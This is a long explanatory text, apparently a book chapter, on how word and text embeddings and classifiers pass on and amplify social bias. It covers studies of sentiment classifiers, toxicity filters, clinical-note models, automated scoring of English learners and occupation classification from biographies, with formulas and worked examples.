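GloVe is more biased than word2vec on one test and less biased on the other, so a developer who wants the less biased embedding has to consider which words the system will process. ConceptNet's vectors do best on both tests. They combine several embeddings with a hand-built network of facts, and a correction step then reduces several kinds of prejudice. Speer concludes from their higher accuracy that there is no trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because ConceptNet's vectors differ from the others in much more than the correction. In the project's own test, the correction step reduced accuracy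 by about 1%.

### Names in film reviews and in German text

Speer's classifier learned from single words, whereas Packer, Halpern and colleagues used whole texts and added a control in *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias. Here's Why That Matters* (2018). They imagined a developer who has only 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews and so trains a linear classifier on top of a pretrained embedding. They added "reviewed by" and a name to the end of the 100 shortest reviews in the test set, then compared the average scores for African-American and European-American names and for male and female names. They repeated this with many different samples of training reviews.

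The scores differed between groups of names, and the pattern depended on which of five embeddings the classifier used. Packer and colleagues used a classifier without a pretrained embedding as a control, and concluded that the sentiment attached to the names came from the embeddings and not from the film reviews. This comparison separates the two sources about as cleanly as possible, but the conditions favoured the embedding. Most of the listed names would be rare or absent in the 2,000 reviews, so a classifier without an embedding could learn little about them. The short reviews also gave each name an unusually large weight.

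Whether this bias matters depends on how the scores are used. Packer and colleagues note that someone looking for a good film to watch loses little, because the top of the list will hardly change. But if a studio paid actors according to the average score of their reviews, the bias could affect their pay.

The effect also appears in other languages and with names from other countries. In *Bias in word embeddings*, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2020) trained GloVe on the German Wikipedia and, separately, on Facebook and Twitter posts about the six main German parties. The Wikipedia vectors contained stronger stereotypes, such as those about professions, while the social media vectors contained more prejudice, meaning good or bad associations with whole groups. They then trained a linear classifier to predict whether a word is positive or negative, and gave it first names typical of nine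 groups: German, Turkish, Polish, Italian, Greek, French, American, Russian and Arabic. Names have no sentiment of their own, so they should score zero. The classifier gave German names positive scores and foreign names negative ones, and the difference between men and women in the embedding passed into the classifier unchanged. They call this process bias diffusion.

They also compared reducing bias in the embedding with reducing it in the classifier. In the embedding, they took words that should be neutral and removed the part of each vector that lay along a sentiment direction, such as the line from "bad" to "good". In the classifier, they adjusted the plane that separates positive from negative words so that it was perpendicular to the sentiment direction. Both methods reduced the bias, but adjusting the classifier was much more effective.

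The formula for z shows why the first method falls short. After the correction, a name's vector has no component along the sentiment direction g, but the classifier's weights come from thousands of labelled words and point partly in other directions. If foreign names also lie near words about crime or immigration, and those words are mostly labelled negative, the names still get negative scores. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues describe how the classifier picks up further associations that the correction of the embedding did not cover. With a plane perpendicular to g, those other directions no longer affect the score.

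Later work gives more reason to doubt that correcting an embedding is enough. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) found in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* that the usual correction can even increase the bias of an occupation classifier. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) write in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* that it is still unclear which aspects of bias such methods remove.

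### Toxicity filters

A low sentiment score for "My name is Shaniqua" harms nobody by itself. But filters for abusive comments use similar methods to control which comments other people can read, and the labels used to train these filters add bias beyond what comes from the word embeddings.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google offshoot, used 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not. Early classifiers trained on these data gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

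The counts make the reason plain. "Gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In the test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same holds for the training data, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic is

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

A comment with this word was about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. A classifier that learns from such data will treat the word as a sign of toxicity even if the word's vector starts out neutral. This can happen even if the raters labeled every comment correctly, because people often used the word as an insult on those pages and there were too few ordinary uses to balance this. "Queer" and "homosexual" were also overrepresented among toxic comments, by factors of five and four, while "atheist" was not.

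To test this explanation, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic, to the training data. They added enough for each of the worst-affected words that the share of toxic texts containing it matched the share of toxic texts overall. They did this separately for different text lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. For a control version, they added 4,620 random passages instead. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting identity words into fixed patterns. Half of the sentences were toxic ("I hate all ...") and half were harmless.

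The measure adds up how far each identity word's false positive rate is from the overall rate. The balanced data reduced this sum by 29%, and the random passages increased it by 5%. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed, with the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one going from 0.960 to 0.959.

All versions had the same architecture, so the labelled data must account for the 29%. The remainder is harder to assign. Some of it may come from imbalances that the extra passages didn't correct, since encyclopedia articles are not much like comments, and some may come from the word vectors, which the experiment did not vary. (*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* did vary them in hate-speech classifiers, and its title gives the result.)

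Dixon and colleagues also distinguish a biased score from an unfair effect. The same shift in z can hurt or favour the same writers, depending on how the score is used. If a website deletes every comment above a threshold, high scores for "gay" lead it to delete comments by people who write about being gay. If moderators instead review all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, they may publish those people's comments first while everyone else waits.

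Jigsaw also made Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. Speer's 2017 ConceptNet post *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* reported that the service rated "Hello, my name is Emily" 4% likely to be toxic and the same sentence with the name Shaniqua 21% likely. "Christianity is a major world religion" scored 37%, and "Islam is a major world religion" scored 66%. Speer took these scores as proof that the service relied on word2vec, but acknowledged in an April 2018 update that this was wrong.

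Jigsaw's team explained the names' higher scores differently. They said that the system's vocabulary included typical white American names but not names like "DeShawn", and that the higher scores were a by-product of how the system handled unknown words. If this is right, the names scored badly because the system had no proper vector for them, not because their vectors carried a bad association. People with those names would get the same treatment either way, and an auditor who looked only at scores couldn't tell which cause was responsible. But a correction that edits associations wouldn't help if the vectors were missing, and a larger vocabulary might give the names the associations that Speer measured.

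### Clinical notes

In hospitals, the more serious error is usually a missed case. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, tested whether an embedding of medical language leads to more missed cases in some groups than in others. They took SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on about two million notes from the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. They froze it and trained a separate small neural network for each of 57 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient would die in hospital or had heart failure. Each network received SciBERT's text vectors, the patient's age and standard severity scores.

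The researchers filled sentence templates with a condition and measured how much this raised or lowered the probability of male and female words. The genders differed significantly for two of eight topics in SciBERT and for seven after additional training on the notes, with most of those seven leaning towards men. Hypertension is about equally common in men and women, but the retrained model associated it with men. Men made up 56% of the hospital's patients with hypertension and also 56% of the patients in most of the prediction tasks, so the patient mix alone gives no reason to link the disease with men in particular.

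For the classifiers, Zhang and colleagues looked mainly at the gap in true positive rate (TPR), also called recall. The gap between men and women was statistically significant in 13 of the 57 tasks, and men did better in 8 of those 13. Hispanic patients had a significant gap in seven tasks and did worse in all seven. Black patients had a significant gap in five tasks and did worse in four. Patients whose main language was not English did better than English speakers in five of the seven tasks with a significant gap.

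With 57 tests at the usual 5% level, about three would be significant by chance alone, so the count for black patients is weak evidence and the count for gender is fairly strong. The largest count was for patients on Medicare, who had a significant gap in 33 tasks, 28 of them in their favour. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, who have more of these diseases. A single threshold tends to catch a larger share of the true cases in a group where cases are common, so much of this gap could arise without any prejudice in the vectors.

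The study does not establish how much of the disparity comes from the embedding. Freezing the embedding keeps the task labels from changing it, but the classifiers on top still learn from those labels, and the study, unlike Packer's, has no classifier without an embedding for comparison. The labels are billing codes that the hospital's billing department assigned after each stay. If doctors overlook heart disease in women, the measured TPR will leave out those cases, as it left out the applicants whom recruiters had overlooked in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues mention other possible causes, for example that women in the data may have more complicated combinations of illnesses, and say they did not try to separate the causes.

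To reduce the gaps, the researchers retrained the embedding against a second network that was trained to infer the patient's gender from the vectors, and rewarded the embedding when that network failed. The number of significant TPR gaps between men and women fell from 13 to 9, but the number of significant gaps in selection rates stayed at 25. A new classifier could still recover protected attributes from the retrained vectors. The remaining gaps may therefore come from the labels, from real medical differences, or from gender information that the retraining didn't remove.

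A static embedding would probably not have been safer. *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2022) found that the static BioWordVec had stronger gender associations than a clinical BERT for mental disorders, sexually transmitted diseases and personality traits, and that some of these associations contradicted the medical literature. The paper compared only the vectors and did not test what a classifier does with them.

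### What changes with fine-tuning

So far the vectors have mostly stayed fixed while the classifier learned w. With fine-tuning, the vectors change as well. For the averaging classifier, one training step on a text with label y and predicted probability p changes the vector of each word in the text to

new v_i = v_i + η × (y − p) × w / n

where η is a small step size. If the text's label is 1, every word in it moves a little in the direction of w, and its score rises. If the label is 0, every word moves the other way. A word that appears mostly in toxic comments will therefore drift towards toxicity, wherever the pretrained embedding had put it. A name that never appears in the task data doesn't move at all, and its score still depends on its pretrained vector. After fine-tuning, a static embedding is thus a mixture: the task labels have rewritten the frequent words, and the rare ones keep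 the associations of the original corpus.

Bias in an embedding can be useful. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues built classifiers to detect sexist comments on the Facebook pages of German political parties, and found that the classifiers worked better the more the bias in the embedding resembled the bias in the comments. The most accurate one, at 92%, used vectors that were trained on sexist comments and then adjusted further while the classifier was trained.

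In BERT and related models, words share the layers that compute their vectors, so fine-tuning also affects words that don't appear in the task data. It therefore takes experiments to find out whether the pretrained associations survive. In *Gender Bias in BERT*, Jentzsch and Turan (2023) fine-tuned seven such models to rate film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). For testing, they made a male and a female version of every review by swapping the gendered words, using three lists that ranged from five pairs of pronouns to 341 pairs of words. They also varied the task data, deleting the gendered words in some versions and including every review in both a male and a female form in others, which produced 63 classifiers in total.

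Of these, 57 showed a highly significant difference between their ratings of the two versions. The male version scored higher in 41 classifiers and the female version in 16. The differences were tiny, averaging between 0.002 and 0.017 in absolute value, so only reviews very close to the cut-off would change category. With 25,000 test reviews, even differences this small are easily significant.

Jentzsch and Turan attribute the bias to the pretrained models, because deleting or balancing the gendered words had no consistent effect, whereas the choice of model did. Classifiers built on ALBERT, for example, had about twice the bias of those built on BERT. The claim about deleting and balancing words is slightly too strong, since every classifier they list as having no significant difference between male and female versions was trained on balanced data. For the smaller RoBERTa model, balancing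 reduced the average advantage of the male versions from between 0.0016 and 0.0020 to 0.0002 or less. Balanced task data can apparently offset some of a pretrained model's bias, at least when the bias is this small to begin with.

Fine-tuning can also bring out associations that were not visible before. *Bias at a Second Glance* (2022) examined three German language models before and after fine-tuning on texts in which students reviewed each other's work. Before fine-tuning, two of the models associated pleasant words more strongly with native names than with foreign names, with average WEAT effect sizes of 1.25 and 1.75. After it, the models had different significant biases, although the study's earlier tests had found no pervasive bias in the student texts. A developer who checks only the downloaded model may therefore miss associations in the fine-tuned one.

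Text embeddings need one change to the original formula. If e(T) is the vector of a whole text T, and T_a and T_b are two versions that differ only in a name, then

z_a − z_b = w · [e(T_a) − e(T_b)]

Without the division by n, how far a name moves the vector depends on the model and the rest of the text. A name may therefore matter a great deal in one application and hardly at all in another. Because a few template sentences can't reliably show this, an auditor has to swap names in many realistic texts.

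The labels still determine w, and a classifier with good text embeddings can follow them closely. *Detecting Sexism in German Online Newspaper Comments with Open-Source Text Embeddings* (2024) trained classifiers on comments from an Austrian newspaper, and they closely imitated the judgements of individual annotators, who often disagree about what is sexist. Two annotators with different standards would therefore produce different filters from the same embedding.

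## When a model exaggerates the imbalance in its data

A classifier that follows its labels closely can still produce a larger imbalance than the labels contain. In an invented set of biographies, everyone is a nurse or a surgeon, and 75% of the women are nurses. Some biographies mention a ward or an operating theatre and are easy to classify. Others mention only a degree, a city and two children. If a woman's biography is this vague, "nurse" will be right about three times in four, so a model that always picks the likelier job will classify every such woman as a nurse. If all the biographies were this vague, the model would classify 100% of the women as nurses, although only 75% are.

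A model reproduces an imbalance if a group that makes up 75% of the people labeled with an outcome also makes up 75% of the people predicted to have it. It amplifies the imbalance if the link between group and outcome is stronger in its predictions than in the labels. The labels alone can explain a reproduced imbalance, but any amplification must come from how the model was built or used.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) give an extreme example in *Mind the Gap*. A company has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants, and its new software scores applicants using only their gender. The best possible score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. With a cut-off of 0.5, the company now hires all the men and none of the women, so the cut-off adds 98 percentage points to a gap of 2. Decisions made with the cut-off match the company's old ones 51% of the time, only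 slightly more than the 50% it would get by hiring each applicant at random with a probability equal to their score.

A cut-off can also hide a gap. If the two rates were 60% and 90%, the same software would hire everyone. The cut-off is not the only possible cause of amplification. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020) found amplification in the probabilities that models assign, before a cut-off turns them into decisions.

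### The cooking pictures

The best-known measurements come from photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a system to name the activity in a picture and the people and objects involved. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking pictures in the training data, but in 16% of the system's predictions for cooking pictures. The gap between women's and men's shares doubled from 34 to 68 percentage points.

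For each activity, the researchers calculated the share of pictures with a man or a woman in the main role, and then how much the more common gender's share rose in the model's predictions. Across 212 activities, the average rise was 0.050. It was 0.072 for activities in which one gender already had more than 70% of the pictures. Only 46% of the activities showed amplification. A second system, which recognised 66 kinds of objects in pictures of people, had an average rise of 0.036.

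The first system named the activity and its participants correctly only about 24% of the time, so associations between labels could settle many doubtful cases. These associations can help a system recognise a spatula because someone is cooking, but they also let cooking influence its guess about the person's gender.

Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the predictions for the whole test set together to keep each activity's gender ratio close to that in the training data. Men's predicted share of the cooking pictures rose from 16% to 20%. Average amplification on the test set fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. The target for cooking was the training data's 33%, so even complete success would have left the original imbalance in place.

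### Measuring amplification in one direction

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several faults in this measure. It counts an object as associated with men if men appear in more than half of its pictures, even when men are overrepresented across the whole dataset. Men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens but 71% of all the pictures, so ovens were associated with women. When the system exaggerated that association, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

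The measure also doesn't distinguish between predicting an object too often for one gender and predicting a gender too often when an object is present. Men's share of the pictures with keyboards rose from 70% to 83% in the predictions because the system predicted "man" too often when there was a keyboard. It actually predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men.

Their replacement calculates the two directions separately. For the effect of group on outcome, which matters most in hiring or moderation, one first computes the change in each group's rate:

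Δ(a, t) = P(T̂ = 1 | A = a) − P(T = 1 | A = a)

Here A is the group, T is the label for outcome t, T̂ is the prediction, and Δ is the change in the group's rate of the outcome from the labels to the predictions. If the group has the outcome more often than average in the labels, Δ keeps its sign. Otherwise its sign is reversed, so that a fall counts as amplification. The measure is the average of these values over all groups and outcomes. Suppose 60% of group a and 40% of group b have a positive label, and the model predicts a positive label for 70% and 30%. The changes are +0.10 and −0.10. Group b is below average, so its change becomes +0.10, and the amplification is 0.10. With two groups and one outcome, the measure is always half the growth in the gap between the groups, which here went from 20 to 40 percentage points.

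By contrast, the hypothetical screener from the section on unequal treatment slightly reduced the imbalance in its labels, but still failed the four-fifths guideline. In the labels, 50% of group A and 30% of group B were qualified, and the screener selected 45% and 31%. Its amplification is therefore (−0.05 − 0.01)/2 = −0.03.

Zero amplification doesn't make a system fair. Amplification is measured against the labels in the data, so a system that perfectly copies biased decisions shows none. Wang and Russakovsky show that the COMPAS risk scores have almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off, despite their unequal false positive rates. They recommend the measure for tasks with a known right answer, and advise against relying on it to judge how a system allocates resources.

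Some uses of language models have no labels to compare the output with. Wang and Russakovsky had a version of BERT fill in the missing pronoun in sentences about occupations. Amplification was 0.137 when measured against an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against how often the words occur together in Wikipedia, and −0.125 against the actual shares of men and women in American occupations. The model's output was the same each time, so a claim that BERT "amplifies" stereotypes means little unless it includes the baseline. Generated text poses another problem, because two captions can describe the same thing in different words. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) proposes a directional measure that accounts for their meaning.

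Small differences in the cut-off or the training run can also change the measured amplification. The object recogniser of Zhao and colleagues predicted "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, although men appeared in only 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the predicted share matched the actual one, average amplification on the older measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001, compared with 0.021 under the original correction. They also found that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ considerably in amplification because training started from different random numbers, so a single run is weak evidence that one design amplifies more than another.

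### Why the most accurate classifier can exaggerate

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, distinguish two causes. They use a simpler definition without groups, in which amplification is the predicted share of a class minus its real share. One cause affects even the best possible classifier. Suppose the commoner class makes up a share p of the cases, and the features in each class follow bell curves with the same spread. Let D be the distance between the averages of the two classes, measured in standard deviations. The most accurate classifier then predicts the commoner class for this share of cases:

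predicted share = 1 − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −log[p / (1 − p)] / D

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If p is 0.75 and D is 3, the classes overlap little and the classifier predicts the more common class about 76% of the time. This rises to about 89% if D is 1, and close to 100% if D is 0.5. When the features barely distinguish the classes, the classifier relies on how common each class is. If both classes are equally common, it predicts neither more often than it occurs, whatever the value of D.

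Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and 75% of the women and 25% of the men are nurses. If the text reveals gender, the most accurate classifier in effect uses a different p for each gender. If it doesn't, the classifier has to use the overall share of nurses, which is 50%. The table shows the formula's results for both cases.

| Distance D | Gender | Women classed as nurses | Men classed as nurses | Female nurses recognised | Male nurses recognised | Accuracy |
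|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | visible | 89% | 11% | 95% | 27% | 78% |
| 1 | hidden | 60% | 40% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | visible | 76% | 24% | 97% | 87% | 94% |
| 3 | hidden | 72% | 28% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

With vague texts and visible gender, directional amplification is 0.14, and the true positive rate (TPR) gap between female and male nurses is 68 points. The model does as badly on female surgeons as on male nurses. Hiding gender removes the TPR gap and makes the model dampen the imbalance instead of amplifying it, but accuracy falls by 9 points. A model trained only for accuracy will therefore use gender. With clear texts, using gender improves accuracy much less and does less damage.

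Leino and colleagues found roughly the predicted pattern in four small data sets, even though real features rarely follow bell curves. In one data set about drug use, where the distance D was 0.86, a class that made up 78% of the data made up about 90% of the model's predictions. They call this kind of amplification unavoidable, in the sense that any correction reduces accuracy, but that applies only while the features stay the same. A developer who obtains longer biographies or a more informative embedding increases D, which both improves accuracy and reduces the amplification.

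### Many weak features

The other cause is avoidable. Developers usually train logistic regression by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to the model's weights. With too few training examples, this procedure gives too much weight to features that each provide only a little information. When most of these weak features point towards the same class, their exaggerated weights add up, and the classifier predicts that class too often.

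Leino and colleagues showed that many weak features can make a classifier predict one class too often. In their artificial data, both classes were equally common and each had one strong feature, but another 1,000 weak features all pointed towards the same class. The classifier predicted that class about 74% of the time instead of 50%. Such an excess shrinks with more training data, and removing it need not reduce accuracy. In a neural network that labelled celebrity photos as attractive or not, deleting weak features from the last layer cut the excess from 7.7 percentage points to 0.2, while accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%.

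Dense embeddings may well supply weak features of this kind, though Leino and colleagues did not test this. An embedding has hundreds of coordinates, and information about a job or a gender is usually spread thinly over many of them. Developers who rely on pretrained embeddings also often have few labelled examples. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (2019) also treats embeddings as a separate source of bias that can lead to amplification, but only as part of a conceptual framework.

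It is unclear how far this mechanism applies to word embeddings, because it requires most of the weak features to point the same way. Word counts are never negative, so it is clear which class a frequent word indicates. In an embedding, one could reverse the sign of any coordinate without losing information, so counting how many point each way means less. Leino and colleagues tested only one text data set, a collection of newsgroup posts about PCs and Macs. About 61% of its features pointed towards the more common class, but the model exaggerated the imbalance by only 1.6 points.

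### Experiments with inverted images

In data about people, it is hard to tell why a model amplifies an imbalance, because group and outcome are related in many ways. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, therefore created artificial groups. They used collections of small pictures of clothes, animals and objects, and randomly divided the categories into a positive and a negative class. They then inverted the colours of some pictures to form one group and used the unaltered pictures as the other.

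This gave them exact control over the imbalance. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. Inverting a picture doesn't change what it shows, but neural networks detected the inversion with 96% to 100% accuracy in preliminary tests and can use it as a clue to the class. They measured amplification with the directional formula and averaged the results over at least 20 models.

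When inversion was unrelated to class, there was no imbalance to amplify. When the two were partly correlated, the networks consistently amplified the imbalance, usually more as it grew.

Unexpectedly, both small and large networks amplified the imbalance more than medium-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suspect that a small network relies on inversion because it can't extract much else, whereas a large one has room to learn both the content and the inversion, and uses the inversion to become more confident. The penalty on large weights, which also limits a network's capacity, had a similar effect. The setting with the least amplification was not the most accurate, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may miss it.

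Once the training set passed a certain size, more data reduced amplification. Amplification was also low with very little data, probably because the networks memorised accidental details and never learned the imbalance properly. It was strongest at the start of training, when the networks had learned to detect inversion but could not yet recognise the objects, and then mostly declined.

Hall and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the roles, so that the networks had to detect inversion and the object in the picture determined the group. This time the networks dampened the imbalance early in training. In another experiment, the researchers blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group and varied which was more visible. The networks dampened the imbalance when the group was hard to see and amplified it when the group was much easier to see than the class. In the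 table above, amplification likewise required visible gender and vague evidence about the job.

All of these tasks involved two classes of images, and Hall and colleagues warn that language models and recommendation systems may behave differently. The exact effects of network size or training time can't be carried over to text. The condition about relative difficulty is easier to transfer, because it follows from the arithmetic of guessing and doesn't depend on images.

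Text embeddings often make group membership very easy to recognise. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), a simple linear model predicted applicants' self-reported gender from the embeddings of their applications with an AUC of 99.6%, meaning it gave a randomly chosen woman a more "female" score than a randomly chosen man 99.6% of the time. Few systems can recognise a good applicant so reliably, so the conditions for amplification are probably common in hiring. This is a prediction, not a measurement of amplification in hiring systems.

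The same reasoning helps explain why correcting an embedding can backfire. Prost and colleagues found that their occupation classifier became more biased after the correction, and they attribute this to the classifier receiving a less noisy signal of gender. A method that reduces the noise in gender information without removing the information makes gender easier to recognise.

### One model for two groups

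Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, ask what happens when two groups share a model. They compare the difference in error between the groups under a joint model with the difference under two separate models, each trained on one group:

amplification = (error gap with one joint model) / (error gap with two separate models)

A value above 1 means that sharing a model widens the gap. This measure is based on errors, while the directional measure is based on the rate of positive predictions, so a system can amplify bias by one definition and not the other.

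They derive formulas for the expected errors of a simplified neural network without the usual non-linear steps, and confirm them in simulations. Amplification can occur even if both groups are equally large and no misleading feature is correlated with group membership. The groups need only differ in how their features vary or in how the features relate to the outcome. Collecting equal numbers of examples from women and men may therefore not prevent amplification.

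Amplification was especially strong when the model had more parameters than training examples and the number of features was close to the number of examples. In these large models, stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) or shorter training brought the amplification ratio back towards 1. A classifier with several hundred embedding coordinates and several hundred labelled texts also has about as many features as examples, but the study did not include one.

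A joint model can also help the group with worse data. In a test with coloured handwritten digits, the researchers gave 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones a wrong label. A separate model for green digits learned badly, whereas a joint model benefited from the cleaner red examples and had a much smaller gap between the colours. The theory assumes roughly bell-shaped data and a linear model, so it is more useful for deciding what to check in a real classifier than for predicting how much that classifier will amplify an imbalance.

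### Scoring the answers of English learners

*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this exaggeration directly in the automated scoring of schoolwork. It used short written answers from a science test for eighth-graders in California, each of which human raters had given 0, 1 or 2 points. About 14% of the answers came from students who were still learning English, and few of those answers received the top score.

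The researchers chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each, but trained on only about 1,400 per question to imitate a smaller test. By their figures, about 200 of these came from English learners, and roughly 5 to 26 of those had the top score. They fine-tuned BERT ten times on each question's answers. For all five questions, the gap in top scores between other students and English learners was significantly larger in the predictions than in the human ratings.

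The gap grew by between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of its original size. Wang and Russakovsky's average would give half the number of points. This is a small effect for the group as a whole, but it means that some students lost a top score that human raters had given them, or that some others gained one they had not earned. The paper breaks the growth in the gap down into these errors:

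growth in gap = (FP of others − FP of learners) + (FN of learners − FN of others)

FP is the share of a group that wrongly receives the top score, and FN is the share that wrongly misses it.

Wang and colleagues blame the scarcity of good answers by English learners. Training minimises the average error over all answers, so a group's influence is proportional to its size. The model learns what a good answer looks like almost entirely from fluent speakers, and may treat their phrasing as part of a correct answer. Even among answers with the same score, BERT's vectors distinguished those by learners from the rest, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.83.

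The researchers also added 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners to the training data, which partly tests whether the scarcity of such answers causes the amplification. Amplification fell clearly for three questions, hardly changed for one and rose slightly for another. The variation between training runs was often as large as these changes, so the evidence for this explanation is moderate. The study did not compare different embeddings, so it cannot show how much of the effect was already present in the pretrained model.

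An earlier study of middle-school science answers, *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result on data size. It found no bias or widened gap when the training data included about 30,000 or 1,000 answers from English learners, but found possible problems with about 200. Neither result settles the question for essays. A grader can try to separate knowledge from wording in a science answer, but an essay grader is often supposed to judge the wording, so a lower score for unusual phrasing isn't automatically an error.

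Feser and Tschisgale (2026) looked at language quality directly in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*. They used 116 explanations by German ninth-graders of why an astronaut in space can hear a colleague only when their helmets touch. An expert had rated the physics and the language separately, ignoring spelling. Nine scoring systems each paired one of three text embeddings with one of three classifiers, and two large language models scored the answers from written instructions.

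All eleven systems were more likely to underrate a student's physics when the student's language was weaker. Each step down a five-level language scale multiplied the odds of underrating by about 1.3 to 3.9, though the result was not statistically significant for every system. The study measures errors against an expert's scores, not amplification between groups. But the two language models erred in the same direction without any training on these students' scores, so a shortage of examples in the task data cannot be the only reason scoring systems mistake weak language for weak understanding.

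## Job classification and candidate scoring

Hiring software can put people at a disadvantage by getting their occupation wrong. A recruiter looking for surgeons may use a program to sort thousands of professional biographies from the web. If the program labels a female surgeon a nurse, the recruiter never sees her. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) measured how often such errors happen to women and to men, and many later studies have reused its data.

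### Guessing occupations from biographies

The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. Sixteen snapshots from 2014 to 2018 yielded 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. Half of the biographies had 72 words or fewer. The researchers inferred gender from the pronouns, so the data contain only women and men. They removed each biography's first sentence, which names the job. They then trained classifiers on 258,370 of the biographies to predict the job from the remaining text, and tested them on another 99,335.

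They compared three ways of representing a text:

- Word counts, in their simplest form, record only which words occur. A logistic regression learns a separate weight for each word.
- Averaged embeddings take the mean of the fastText vectors of all the different words in the biography, and a logistic regression works on that mean.
- A neural network starts from the same fastText vectors, reads the words in order, and learns how much weight, called attention, to give each of them.

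For each occupation, they computed the true positive rate (TPR) gap, which is the rate for women minus the rate for men. Equality of opportunity requires a gap of zero. With word counts as input, the classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 percentage points.

In all three systems, the gap favored the gender that made up most of the occupation. The correlation between the share of women and the gap was 0.85 with word counts, 0.86 with averaged embeddings and 0.82 with the neural network. By the arithmetic of amplification, any accurate classifier should show this pattern if it can detect gender and often has little other information to use.

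A correlation measures how closely the gap follows the imbalance, but not the gap's typical size. For the same biographies, *What's in a Name?* (2019) reports a root mean square gap of 17.3 points across occupations for its baseline classifier. Squaring the gaps before averaging keeps advantages for women in some jobs from cancelling advantages for men in others.

The problem also appears when a language model does the classifying. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, to name the occupation in a smaller version of the dataset. The overall gap was only 6 points, but the root mean square of the gaps across occupations was 28.5. The small sample may inflate the second figure, because a handful of male dietitians or female rappers can produce a large gap by chance. The second figure therefore does not prove that Llama does worse than the older classifiers.

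### How missed people compound an imbalance

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that such gaps make an occupation look even less balanced than it is. Let π be the share of women in an occupation. Among the people whom the classifier correctly recognises, the share of women is

π′ = π × TPR(women) / [π × TPR(women) + (1 − π) × TPR(men)]

According to the theorem, π′ is smaller than π if women are a minority (π is below 0.5) and have the lower TPR. Replacing TPR(men) in the denominator of π′ with the smaller TPR(women) reduces the denominator to TPR(women), because π and 1 − π add up to 1. The real denominator is therefore larger than TPR(women), so π′ is smaller than π × TPR(women) / TPR(women), which is π.

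The proof does not depend on women being a minority, because a lower TPR reduces any group's share. When the group is a minority, the reduction moves its share further from balance, which is what the researchers mean by compounding. The same argument applies to men in occupations where they are the minority.

Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. With the rates from the word-count model,

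π′ = 0.146 × 0.545 / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.0796 / 0.6859 = 0.116

Women therefore make up 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier recognises. Each pass multiplies the ratio of women to men by 0.545/0.71, or 0.77. If the recognised surgeons went through a second system with the same rates, the share of women would fall to about 9%, and after ten passes to about 1%.

The paper's own simulation works differently. It uses the neural network, and it does not keep the rates fixed. The researchers fitted a straight line to the relation between an occupation's gender balance and its TPR gap, and then recalculated the gap in every round. As a group gets rarer, its disadvantage grows, so each round removes a larger proportion of those who are left. (The printed formula adds the gap where the paper's definition requires subtracting it. This is presumably a misprint, since as printed it would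 make the smaller group grow.)

Both calculations assume that the only candidates in each round are the people recognised in the previous one. Real labour markets have newcomers, and few people pass through ten classifiers in a row. The theorem covers only correct classifications, but a recruiter who filters for surgeons also sees the people the software wrongly labels as surgeons. The result still holds for a single round. If past discrimination helped produce the 14.6%, the result is also an example of what Hellman calls compounding injustice.

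### What the embedding adds

The word-count classifier uses no pretrained vectors, yet its gaps follow the occupational imbalance as closely as those of the other two classifiers. The biographies and job labels are enough to produce the pattern, so replacing the embedding with word counts would not remove it.

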